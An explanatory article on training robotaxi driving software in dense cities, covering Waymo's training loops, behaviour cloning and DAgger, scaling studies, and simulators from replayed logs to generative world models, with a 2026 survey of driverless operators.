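# Training self-driving cars in dense cities: real streets, simulation, and the safety checks before deployment

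## How a self-driving system is trained, and where the street comes in

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Companies that sell rides in these cars call them robotaxis. As of late 2026, passengers can ride in one with nobody in the driver's seat in more than a dozen American cities, in Dubai and in parts of China. City streets are hard for the software because so much depends on what other people do next. Pedestrians step out between parked cars, delivery drivers block lanes, and cyclists swerve without signaling. Developers can't write a rule for every such case in advance, so they rely on machine learning, in which they adjust a program's many internal numbers, called parameters, until its output scores well.

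Developers train self-driving software on recordings of traffic and in simulators, test the result, and only then install it in the cars that carry passengers. These cars do not learn to drive by trial and error on public streets, but they do record what happens there, and developers use the recordings to develop the next version.

### One street, from sensors to planned path

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a San Francisco street with one lane each way. A delivery van is double-parked in the car's lane, and a cyclist beside the van is moving out to pass it. The car can wait, follow the cyclist, or cross the centre line and go round them both.

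The sensors first detect what is there. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi business, combines three kinds, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures the shape of the van and the width of the gap beside it. Cameras detect the van's hazard lights and the colour of the traffic signal beyond. Radar measures how fast the cyclist is moving, and it keeps working when heavy rain, fog or dust block a camera's view. A high-definition map that Waymo prepares beforehand shows the lane markings that the van may be hiding.

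From these inputs the software builds a description of the scene, predicts where the cyclist and the oncoming cars will be over the next few seconds, and produces a planned path: perhaps a slow curve across the centre line once the cyclist is clear. The learned function that leads from sensing to a planned path, or straight to a control command, is the driving policy. In symbols,

*a* = π_θ(*o*)

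where *o* is what the car senses, *a* is the path or command, and θ is the set of parameters. Training changes θ. Driving only computes *a* from *o*.

Often, interpreting a scene is harder than measuring it. A van that has stopped to unload may look much the same in lidar data as a van at the back of a queue, but the car should overtake only the first. A user of a London trial service reported this error in 2026, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which relays an article in the magazine Autocar. The car, running software from the British company Wayve, stopped behind a car parked in the middle of Whitehall as though it had reached the end of a queue. The safety driver, a person in a test car who can take control, had to drive round the parked car. Taking control in this way is called a takeover.

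The most direct way to train a policy to get past the van is to record people driving past such vans and have the policy copy them. This is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer treats each recorded moment as an example and adjusts the policy to output what the human did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts and receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. It might gain points for getting past the van and lose points for a collision. Training then raises the probability of the actions that earn more reward. On a real street, a beginner policy might hit many cyclists before it learned to avoid them, so developers run this kind of training almost entirely in simulators.

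Tests differ in a similar way. In an open-loop test, the policy runs against a recording, so the recorded cyclist follows the same line even if the car edges into her. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next, so the cyclist may brake or swerve. Waymo argues that replay alone is insufficient and that RL needs traffic that reacts. Some simulators produce these reactions with a world model, a learned model that generates what the sensors would show next, given the car's actions.

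A policy can do well in training and still fail when it meets a double-parked van. This can happen if most of its training recordings come from wide suburban roads, where double-parked vans are much rarer than in San Francisco. Engineers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use distribution shift. If the difference is between the simulator and the street, such as simulated cyclists giving way more readily than real ones, they call it a sim-to-real gap. They also use that term for the resulting loss of performance.

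Developers limit the damage by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is designed to drive. Before removing the safety driver, a company assembles a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Afterwards, it counts rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the car, and compares its crash rate over those miles with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

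### Waymo's two training loops

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes how the company trains its cars. Waymo derives three systems from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's path. The Simulator generates streets, traffic and sensor data for the Driver to practise with. The Critic is a learned evaluator that scores driving, both in simulation and in logs from the road. Waymo gives no measurements of how well each part works.

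That network has a fast component and a slow one. The fast component, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time into a list of objects and into embeddings, which are strings of numbers that summarise the scene for other networks. The slow component is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and tuned it on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. In the scene with the van, this component would naturally supply the judgement that the van is unloading. Its output is only advisory because, as Waymo concedes, such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning. A third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict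 what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

Waymo first adapts the foundation model to each of the three jobs, which yields a large teacher model for each. The teachers are too big to run in a car in real time, or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles in a data centre, so Waymo distils each one by training a smaller student model to reproduce what it does. The student Driver runs in the car, the student Simulator runs most of the tests, and the student Critic reviews the driving logs. Waymo says the students retain the teachers' superior performance, but it publishes no comparison. A small model would most plausibly fall short on rare scenes, which barely affect an average score.

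Reinforcement learning is part of what Waymo calls the inner loop, which runs entirely in simulation. The Simulator can alter a real scene. Engineers set the weather or time of day with a text prompt and separately specify what the other road users and traffic lights do. For example, they can take a recorded scene with a van and a cyclist, change it to a rainy dusk, and move the cyclist a metre further out. The Driver attempts each version and receives rewards or penalties for its actions, which the training uses to adjust its parameters.

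The outer loop starts on the street. Suppose that on a paid trip the car sat behind the van for two minutes when it could have passed safely. The Critic searches the logs and flags the episode as poor driving. Copying the log would teach the Driver the same mistake, so Waymo generates better alternatives, such as a slow pass after the cyclist has gone, and trains the Driver on those. The Simulator then tests the revised Driver, and the Critic checks that the fault is fixed. Waymo releases the new version only when its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". *10 AI Lessons* adds that complaints and comments from riders and communities also point to episodes worth examining, that software labels the data automatically, and that human engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

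The software in a Waymo car carrying passengers appears to stay fixed between releases, though Waymo doesn't say so outright. The order of the steps (flag, correct, retrain, test, release) would make little sense if the parameters were also changing in traffic, and Waymo explicitly places the trial and error of RL inside the simulator. When Waymo writes that its Driver learns "from its own vast experience", the natural reading is that the fleet gathers the experience and the learning happens afterwards, in a data centre.

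Real streets have become more important to Waymo's training. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but it now has far more fully autonomous miles than recorded human ones. Waymo says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a human at the wheel can replicate what a car encounters when it is fully in charge. Waymo benefits from this claim because it has the most fully autonomous miles, but the claim has a sound basis. When a safety driver takes over, developers can't see what the driving policy would have done next.

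Waymo also argues that a separate Critic prevents the Driver from "grading its own homework", but the separation is only partial because the Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model. If that model represents a hazard badly, the simulated streets could lack it and the Critic could miss it too. Rider complaints and engineers' own reviews of the logs offer some protection because they do not depend on the model.

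A separate validation layer in the car also tests each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It should, for example, stop the Driver from pulling out round the van into an oncoming bus. Waymo calls the layer independent and AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning. According to the December 2025 account, the World Decoder supplies signals for validating paths, so the check may depend partly on the same perception as the plan. Neither account gives the share of paths that the layer rejects.

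### Who carries passengers without a driver in late 2026

Waymo has by far the largest American service, with 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities, according to *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in December. It has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles reduced Waymo's operational design domain by barring it from freeways after incidents involving construction zones and a police vehicle. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but still operates on California's surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

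Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. It serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, but in Santa Monica, where it started in November, it carries only employees and their friends and families (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). Las Vegas riders have paid for Zoox trips since August and have been able to book them through Uber since 16 November (Infobae, *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra*, 2026). Motional, which Hyundai backs, announced on 2 December that it had removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas cars.

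Tesla is harder to classify. In November it was serving riders in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a supervising driver sits in each car, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The service may not be driverless in all eight cities, since some of the company's Model Y robotaxis still carried safety monitors in October, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026). Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's own safety report, which gives 3.1 million miles with no employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October. About two-thirds of those miles were in Austin, and the rest were in five other cities.

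On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. The live counter on Tesla's safety page showed 3.6 million miles on 25 October, up about half a million in a week. At that pace it would have reached roughly 6.5 million by the announcement, so either the service began adding miles much faster or the larger figure includes more than rider-only miles.

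Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service, is the largest operator in China. Baidu (2026) reports fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, with driverless testing in Hong Kong and open-road testing in London, so not all 30 cities in its "global footprint" have a driverless service. Passengers also ride with no one in the driver's seat in Beijing's Yizhuang district, where Baidu and Pony.ai operate, according to the Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). The carmaker Xpeng said in November that it had begun passenger rides with no driver in the front seat, according to the Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026), which cites Xpeng's chairman.

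Wayve's cars are not yet driverless. Its London rides with Uber, which began on 3 September under a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, still have a licensed driver at the wheel, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026).

Few of these companies explain their training in as much detail as Waymo. Baidu has described one tool, a simulator called Apollo World, which it launched on 3 November and already uses to train Apollo Go. It generates camera and lidar data for up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu's fleet drove much further than that in the third quarter, covering about 34 million autonomous kilometres, or some 370,000 km a day, so the simulator's value must come from the situations it produces rather than the distance.

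According to the same article, Tesla trains an end-to-end network on video of human driving. Such a network is a single learned system that turns sensor data into driving decisions, with no hand-built stages in between. Wayve (2026) also describes its technology as end-to-end, and its cars do not use high-definition maps. Waymo objects that engineers cannot easily see how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision, so it keeps an explicit list of objects and road features that other software can check. It also says cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale, and cites its 200 million miles as proof. Those miles show that a car with lidar, radar and maps can run such a service, but none were driven by a camera-only car, so they do not show whether one would do worse.

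## Recording city driving and learning to imitate it

A company needs recordings of a city's traffic before it can train a driving policy for that city. Most of the early recordings come from test cars that carry a safety driver. Waymo drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in one year with specialists at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). The routes included Masonic Avenue, which has dense traffic, and Valencia Street on a Saturday night, with its many pedestrians and road closures. Waymo used the miles to train the system, check that its simulator was realistic, and measure how well the car drove.

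### What the cars record

A test car records the output of its sensors along with its own position, speed and controls. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* lists external audio receivers alongside the lidar, radar and cameras. Audio helps the car detect sirens, which are often audible before the fire engine comes into view.

Raw logs are large, so developers often condense them before training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study of imitation learning, used a condensed record. It contains each road user's position, heading, speed and size, the road as short line segments, and the recent state of each traffic light. In the scene with the double-parked van, such a record would preserve the width of the gap but omit the van's hazard lights.

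Recordings of driving in a dense city include conditions that are rare in suburbs. Waymo (2021) lists San Francisco's hills, tram tracks, cable cars, cyclists, scooters and emergency vehicles. Near the top of a steep street, the road can block every sensor's view of the next crossing. On a foggy evening, the cameras record the same crossing with much less contrast. Pedestrians also step into the road away from crossings. Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving division, also listed double-parked vehicles, construction zones and drivers who run stop signs, and gave the city's density as 19,000 people per square mile.

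### How often the hard cases come up

In October 2017 Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, published a comparison of San Francisco with the suburbs of Phoenix, where Cruise also tested. GM printed a fuller version in its 2018 safety report, with counts per 1,000 miles of autonomous driving.

| Manoeuvre or scenario | San Francisco | Phoenix suburbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1,462 | 919 | 1.6 |
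| Lane change | 772 | 143 | 5.4 |
| Construction blocking the lane | 184 | 10 | 19.1 |
| Passing in the opposing lane | 422 | 17 | 24.3 |
| Navigating construction | 152 | 4 | 39.4 |
| Emergency vehicle | 270 | 6 | 46.6 |

(Some ratios differ slightly from those the rounded counts give.) GM also said that its San Francisco cars predicted 32 times as many possible interactions between road users as its Phoenix cars. For example, a car in San Francisco might have to predict that the driver ahead will brake because a cyclist is about to cut in.

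These are a company's own counts, and the table doesn't define an encounter. Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing* shows that Vogt used the figures to argue that Cruise had chosen a better testing ground than its rivals. DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars* reports his claim that software from the suburbs would need "a complete tear-up" to work in a dense city. The counts don't establish that claim, but they do show that miles alone are a poor measure of what a fleet has encountered.

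Later figures are more limited. Streetsblog USA (2022) reports that Nexar, which sells dashboard cameras, analysed footage from more than 278 million miles of driving and found fewer crashes and near-misses per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco or New York. The study supports the direction of Cruise's comparison but can't confirm the ratios, because it counts crashes and near-misses rather than the situations drivers faced.

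A more recent but second-hand figure comes from the website Live in the Future, which attributes to Waymo a count of 50,000 encounters with emergency vehicles a week in California. Waymo (2026) reports that its whole fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and its safety data page places about 55% of its rider-only miles to date in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. If California still has that share, Waymo's cars there meet roughly 23 emergency vehicles per 1,000 miles, less than a tenth of Cruise's figure for San Francisco. Los Angeles is less dense than San Francisco, and the Waymo figure appears to cover only vehicles on an active call, whereas Cruise may have counted every ambulance in view. The gap is too large to use either number as a general rate.

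### How long a fleet waits for a rare event

If an event happens *r* times per mile, a fleet that drives *m* miles a week will encounter it *rm* times a week on average, or once every 1/(*rm*) weeks. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week. A hypothetical fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, covers 35,000 miles a week and would encounter the same event about once every 29 weeks. If the events are independent and occur at a steady rate, the small fleet has a 16% chance of going a whole year without encountering one.

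One recording is rarely enough to train on. To collect a thousand examples of a rare event, Waymo's fleet would need nearly five years and the 50-car fleet about 550 years, which is one reason developers make variants of rare events in a simulator. For more common events, the collection time depends heavily on the choice of streets. At Cruise's rates, the 50-car fleet would record a thousand passes in the opposing lane in about half a day in San Francisco and in about 12 days in the Phoenix suburbs.

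### Behaviour cloning

To clone human driving, a developer cuts the recordings into moments. For each moment *i* the data hold *oᵢ*, what the car sensed, and *aᵢ*, what the human driver did next. The policy takes *oᵢ* and gives a probability to each action it could choose. The training program compares these probabilities with the human's action and computes a loss, a number that is small when the two agree:

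*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log π_θ(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of moments, and π_θ(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*) is the probability the policy gave to the human's action. A moment adds 0.36 to the sum if that probability was 0.7, and 2.3 if it was only 0.1. The program then changes θ slightly to lower *L* and repeats this over many batches of moments. Training usually stops when the loss no longer falls on recordings kept out of training.

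Early systems produced a single number instead of a set of probabilities. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s. It predicted the steering angle from camera and radar images and could follow lanes on public roads. A single number works well for following a lane but can fail badly when the car comes up behind a double-parked van. Suppose half the recorded drivers wait behind the van and half move three metres to the left. If the loss is the squared distance from what the human did, the best single answer is the average, 1.5 metres to the left, which could take the car into the corner of the van. A policy that assigns a probability to each option can choose one of them instead of averaging.

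In Waymo's study, Baniodeh and colleagues avoid averaging by dividing movement into small steps from a fixed list, much as a language model divides text into pieces of words. They train the model to predict the next step for eight road users at once. During training, the model predicts each step from the recorded steps before it. When it drives, it has to predict from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes.

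### Why small errors compound

The human's actions determine what the car senses next in a recording, but the policy's own actions do once it is driving. Tampuu and colleagues point out that if the human always kept to the middle of the lane, the data contain no example of how to get back from the edge. A small error by the policy can therefore cause distribution shift, putting the car in a position where the policy is more likely to make another error.

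A short calculation gives the worst case. Let the policy make *T* decisions in a row, and let ε be the chance that it errs at any one of them while it is still in situations like those in the recordings. Each step costs 0 if the car drives as the human would and 1 if it doesn't. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is at most ε. Suppose the car never recovers from that error, so that every step from *t* to the end costs 1. That makes *T* − *t* + 1 costly steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

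extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε(*T* − *t* + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ ε*T*²

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell published a bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with ε*T*², where ε is the chance of an error at each decision and *T* is the number of decisions. Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second gives *T* = 100. If ε = 0.001 and the car never recovers from an error, the expected number of mistakes is 5.05, and the looser bound ε*T*² is 10. If the car recovered from each error at once, the expected number would be only ε*T* = 0.1. The worst case is much higher because, although about 90% of these ten-second stretches contain no error, an error in one of the others spoils about half the stretch on average. Over thirty seconds, the worst-case number rises about ninefold, to 45, while ε*T* only triples.

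The bound is an upper limit, and most cars do better because a slight drift in a lane is easy to correct. It also assumes that ε holds for the kind of driving in question. A car that makes an error one time in a thousand across all recorded driving could make one time in ten beside double-parked vans. The calculation also gives every second of bad driving the same weight, whether the car is hesitating or in the path of a bus.

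Developers can reduce the problem by adding examples of recovery to the training data. They can shift and rotate camera images so that the car seems to have drifted, and pair each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back. They can also disturb the steering while a human drives and record the correction, though Tampuu and colleagues warn that this may be too dangerous on real roads. ChauffeurNet, an imitation system from Waymo researchers, received a simplified overhead view of the scene instead of camera images, which made it much easier to alter the car's path. Its training data included artificial collisions and departures from the road.

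DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects expert corrections for situations the policy reaches while driving. A policy cloned from human recordings drives first, sometimes alternating with the expert, and the system records the situations it encounters. An expert then provides the right action for each one. The developer adds these examples to the old ones, retrains on the whole set and repeats the cycle.

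If the retrained policy errs at a rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost grows roughly as *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the cost of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the extra cost is again 0.1 when *u* is 1, and 0.5 when a mistake takes five steps to correct. The result assumes that the expert can judge these situations correctly, that the policy is capable of learning the answers, and that the cycle runs often enough. It also assumes that mistakes can be corrected. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the drive, as a collision can, *u* approaches *T* and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

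Using DAgger on a real street means letting an imperfect policy drive, and the nearest practical equivalent is the record of takeovers by safety drivers. An expert's time is expensive, and a car can go wrong in endless ways. In a simulator, software can act as the expert. Tampuu and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues, who first trained an agent with access to the true map of the road. That agent then corrected a camera-only policy as it drove. The corrected policy was drastically better than a camera-only policy trained on the original demonstrations.

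### Causal confusion

A policy can also match human actions for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a car waits at a red light for a minute and is recorded ten times a second. In 599 of the 600 recorded moments, the driver keeps the car still. In the last, the light turns green and the driver sets off. A policy that receives the car's speed as input could learn to keep the car still whenever it is already still, which is right 99.8% of the time but ignores the traffic light. This policy would do very well in an open-loop test on the recording, but on the street it would never set off from a stop.

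Researchers call this causal confusion. The policy relies on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it. Similarly, if a camera can see the brake warning light on the dashboard, the policy may learn to brake when that light is on, even though braking turns the light on. More sensors and a longer memory can make the problem worse by adding more misleading cues. Waymo's study gives the model five seconds of history, so it too can use cues from past speed.

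More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because they contain the same misleading cue. A closed-loop test can reveal the fault, since the car fails to move when the light turns green. DAgger can then help correct it. The expert labels those moments "go", so the data now include many cases in which a stationary car should move.

Most recorded driving is straight and steady, so a policy can lower its average loss by copying this more precisely while getting worse at rare manoeuvres. Tampuu and colleagues cite a case where more training data made a policy generalise less well. One remedy is to give rare examples more weight. Hawke and colleagues weighted examples by steering angle and speed, and found this so effective that they saw no need for artificial data.

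### What more data and computing power bring

Waymo's study is the largest published test of how much imitation improves with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues used only miles driven entirely by human safety drivers. The data cover 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, in 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds. The segments include construction zones, emergency vehicles, and busy intersections in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The researchers made 541 million training examples from these segments, each with five seconds of history and eleven seconds of future to predict. The examples start only 1.5 seconds apart, so they overlap heavily and contain much less independent experience than their number suggests.

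The researchers trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). At each level, they looked for the best balance between model size and number of examples. The best model size grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of language models trained with the same compute, which suits software that has to run in a car.

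The loss fell steadily as compute grew, but the curve bent, and a formula with a fixed floor fitted better:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

Here *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows and the loss approaches a floor, *L*∞. Part of that floor may come from unpredictability, since no model can know whether a pedestrian will change her mind. The researchers mainly suspect the limited data, the overlapping examples and the condensed record of the scene. If they are right about the record, adding details it omits, such as hazard lights, would lower the floor, but adding more examples without those details would not.

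They also used open-loop measures of how far predicted paths were from the paths people actually took. The main one takes 12 representative paths from the model and counts only the distance of the closest. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance to waiting behind the van and 5% to passing it, and the human passes. The model scores well if one of its 12 paths passes the van, even though a car following its most likely path would still be waiting. A second measure weights each path by its probability, so the model would score worse. Neither measure takes account of what the car might hit, so a path half a metre too close to the cyclist scores the same as one half a metre too far from her.

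The closed-loop test therefore matters more. The researchers gave each model a route to drive in 30-second simulated scenarios, where some road users followed recorded movements and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the test program chose one close to the average, with some preference for progress. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress differed significantly from the human driver's. Failures fell as training compute grew, in step with the open-loop measures.

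Earlier studies had often found that good open-loop scores did not predict good closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues reply that those studies compared models of different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. On that evidence, open-loop scores are a reasonable guide for choosing between sizes of one model, but a much weaker one for choosing between designs. The study's failure count includes both collisions and driving that was merely slower or faster than the human's, so failures could fall without an equal fall in collisions. The researchers say they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a law for either kind of measure.

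Other work suggests that the gains from more data can level off much sooner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested cloned policies on unseen scenes in a simulator called GPUDrive, counting collisions, departures from the road and progress towards the goal. Improvement approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. The models and data differ too much from Waymo's for a direct comparison, but both studies found diminishing returns. The choice of scenes to add probably matters more as the total grows. Baniodeh and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found significant gains from increasing the share of rare scenarios. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is another way to improve a policy, because its reward can penalise collisions directly.

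Robotaxis have no human driver to imitate, but they do record the people driving around them. To test how useful such recordings are, the Waymo researchers trained models on the other road users alone and tested them on the recording car's own path. Ten miles of observation were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration. At that rate, 4 million robotaxi miles a week would be equivalent to roughly 1 million demonstrated miles, and the fleet would match the study's whole data set in five to seven weeks. This is a large extrapolation, because all the study's recordings came from cars with a human driver, and people may drive differently around a car without one.

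## Building a simulator from recorded traffic

Developers also use traffic recordings to build simulators. A driving simulator has to simulate other road users' behavior and the car's sensor readings. Some simulators skip the sensor readings and give the driving policy a list of objects and their positions. The main kinds of simulator differ in whether the traffic and scenery are created by hand, taken from recordings or generated by learned models.

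### Worlds built by hand

CARLA, an open-source simulator released in 2017, uses a video game engine to draw what a car's cameras would capture. People modelled its streets, vehicles and pedestrians. A developer can put a double-parked van on any street, send a cyclist past it at a chosen speed, and repeat the scene exactly. Because the program placed every object, it can label each one correctly and automatically. CARLA suits early work on perception and controlled tests of a single manoeuvre. The main expense is the labour of modelling each new street, and the simulated world contains only what its builders thought to include.

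Simulated traffic is usually less realistic than the graphics. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that CARLA's road users follow hand-written rules. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of simulator has made good progress on appearance, but that varied and realistic behaviour remains a major challenge. A rule may send every simulated cyclist round a van in the same smooth curve, and a policy that handles those cyclists may not handle one who wobbles or stops.

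### Replaying a recording

In replay, the simulator moves every other road user along its recorded path, and the policy controls only the car that made the recording. This takes little work because nobody has to program the other road users' behaviour, and their movements are all real. Replay works well for checking whether new perception software still detects the same objects, or what a new policy would do in the first moments of a scene. It becomes misleading once the policy drives differently from the person in the recording.

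Suppose a test car was approaching a double-parked van at 10 metres a second, about 22 miles an hour, with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. The human driver held that speed for three seconds before braking, and the driver behind braked after that. In the replay, a new policy drives the test car and brakes at once, at 3 metres per second squared, in case someone steps out from behind the van. After *t* seconds, it is 1.5*t*² metres behind the test car's recorded position. The car behind still follows its recorded movements, so the gap closes when 1.5*t*² = 12, after about 2.8 seconds. The replayed car then drives through the policy's car at a closing speed of 8.5 metres a second, and the simulator counts a collision.

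A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped two metres short. The policy failed the test because it acted cautiously. Replay can also hide a policy's faults. If the recorded cyclist stopped to let the test car through, she will stop in the replay too, even if the policy has given her no reason to.

Montali and colleagues conclude that replayed road users appear far more aggressive than real ones, because nothing makes them change course.

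### Road users that react

Researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind built Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded traffic but lets the other road users respond. Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 100,000 traffic recordings from dense urban areas. The simulator loads the map and the first second of a recording, then a model controls each road user's movements. Waymax represents vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes and does not simulate sensors, so it can test planning but not perception.

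Waymax is fast because it doesn't simulate sensors. Fu and colleagues report that a machine with eight graphics processors, of a type first sold in 2017, can run all of the roughly 44,000 evaluation scenes in under two minutes. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so together they cover nearly 100 hours of traffic. GPUDrive, the simulator used in the probing study of cloned policies, also runs scenes made of simple shapes on graphics processors.

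The reactive cars that come with Waymax follow the intelligent driver model, a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000:

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²],  with *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver would like, and *s* the gap to the car in front. The desired gap, *s*\*, is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, a following time *T* multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δ*v*. The constants *a* and *b* are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. In the example with the van, Δ*v* would rise as soon as the policy braked, and the car behind would slow down. In Waymax, a car controlled this way changes only its speed and stays on its recorded path, so it can't swerve.

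Unlike replayed cars, which don't react to the car being trained, rule-following cars give way too readily. Fu and colleagues trained a policy among rule-following cars, and it collided in 6.5% of scenes with that kind of traffic but in 25% of scenes with replayed traffic. Some of the extra collisions must happen because replayed cars don't react. But a policy trained among replayed cars collided in only 8.7% of replayed scenes, so the first policy had probably learned to rely on other cars to stop.

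Learned road users should fall between these extremes. Many of the best-scoring ones derive from SMART, a small network with about 7 million parameters. It predicts each road user's next half-second of movement by choosing from a fixed list of moves, much as Waymo's imitation model does, and its errors compound in the same way. CAT-K reduces this problem by letting the network move the simulated road users during training. At each step, it picks whichever of the network's most probable moves stays closest to the recording. This gives the network examples of recovering from small deviations without an expert to supply them.

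A list of boxes also omits some of the reasons for people's behaviour. A driver may slow at a blind corner because a parked lorry hides the crossing street, but the data may show only that she slowed. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) adds a model that learns from lidar recordings to predict which parts of the scene will be occupied. On nuPlan, another public set of recordings, the collision rate in the scenes with the most hidden road users was 58% for a comparable simulator without lidar, 43% for one that received lidar directly, and 15% for AutoWorld.

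AutoWorld was also tested with one car controlled by a separate planner. That car collided with simulated road users at a rate of 10.5% with a rule-based planner and 13% with a learned one. In an earlier system called Nexus, the rates were 35% and 38%. Even AutoWorld's rates are far above those of real traffic over a few seconds, so a developer who used it for testing would have to work out which collisions the simulator caused.

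### Camera scenes reconstructed from logs

Testing the complete driving software requires images as well as positions. One way to get them is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded street as a huge number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity. A fitting program draws the blobs as they would look from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. The colour of a pixel is

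*C* = Σᵢ *cᵢαᵢ* Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − *αⱼ*)

where the blobs run from nearest to farthest, *cᵢ* is the colour of blob *i*, and *αᵢ* is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour. One behind it with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%.

After fitting, the program can draw the street from positions near the original route, such as half a metre to the left, so a developer can rerun a real incident with the car on a slightly different path. Each scene needs its own recording and fitting run, and the developer still needs a model of how other road users move.

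The method fails where the recording has gaps. If the test car waited behind the double-parked van throughout, its cameras captured very little of the van's far side or the kerb beyond it. When a policy steers the car out to pass, the program has to draw surfaces it has no images of, and they may appear as smears or holes. Any mistake the policy makes then could be caused by these flaws in the image.

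### Generative world models

A generative world model can fill such gaps, because it produces new sensor data from patterns it learned in many other scenes. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates realistic, interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The announcement doesn't mention radar, which Waymo's cars also use.

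Engineers control the model through language, scene layout and driving actions. With language and scene layout, they can change the weather, traffic lights and other road users, as Waymo does in its inner loop, and also create new road layouts and entirely new scenes. With driving actions, they can change what the car does, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

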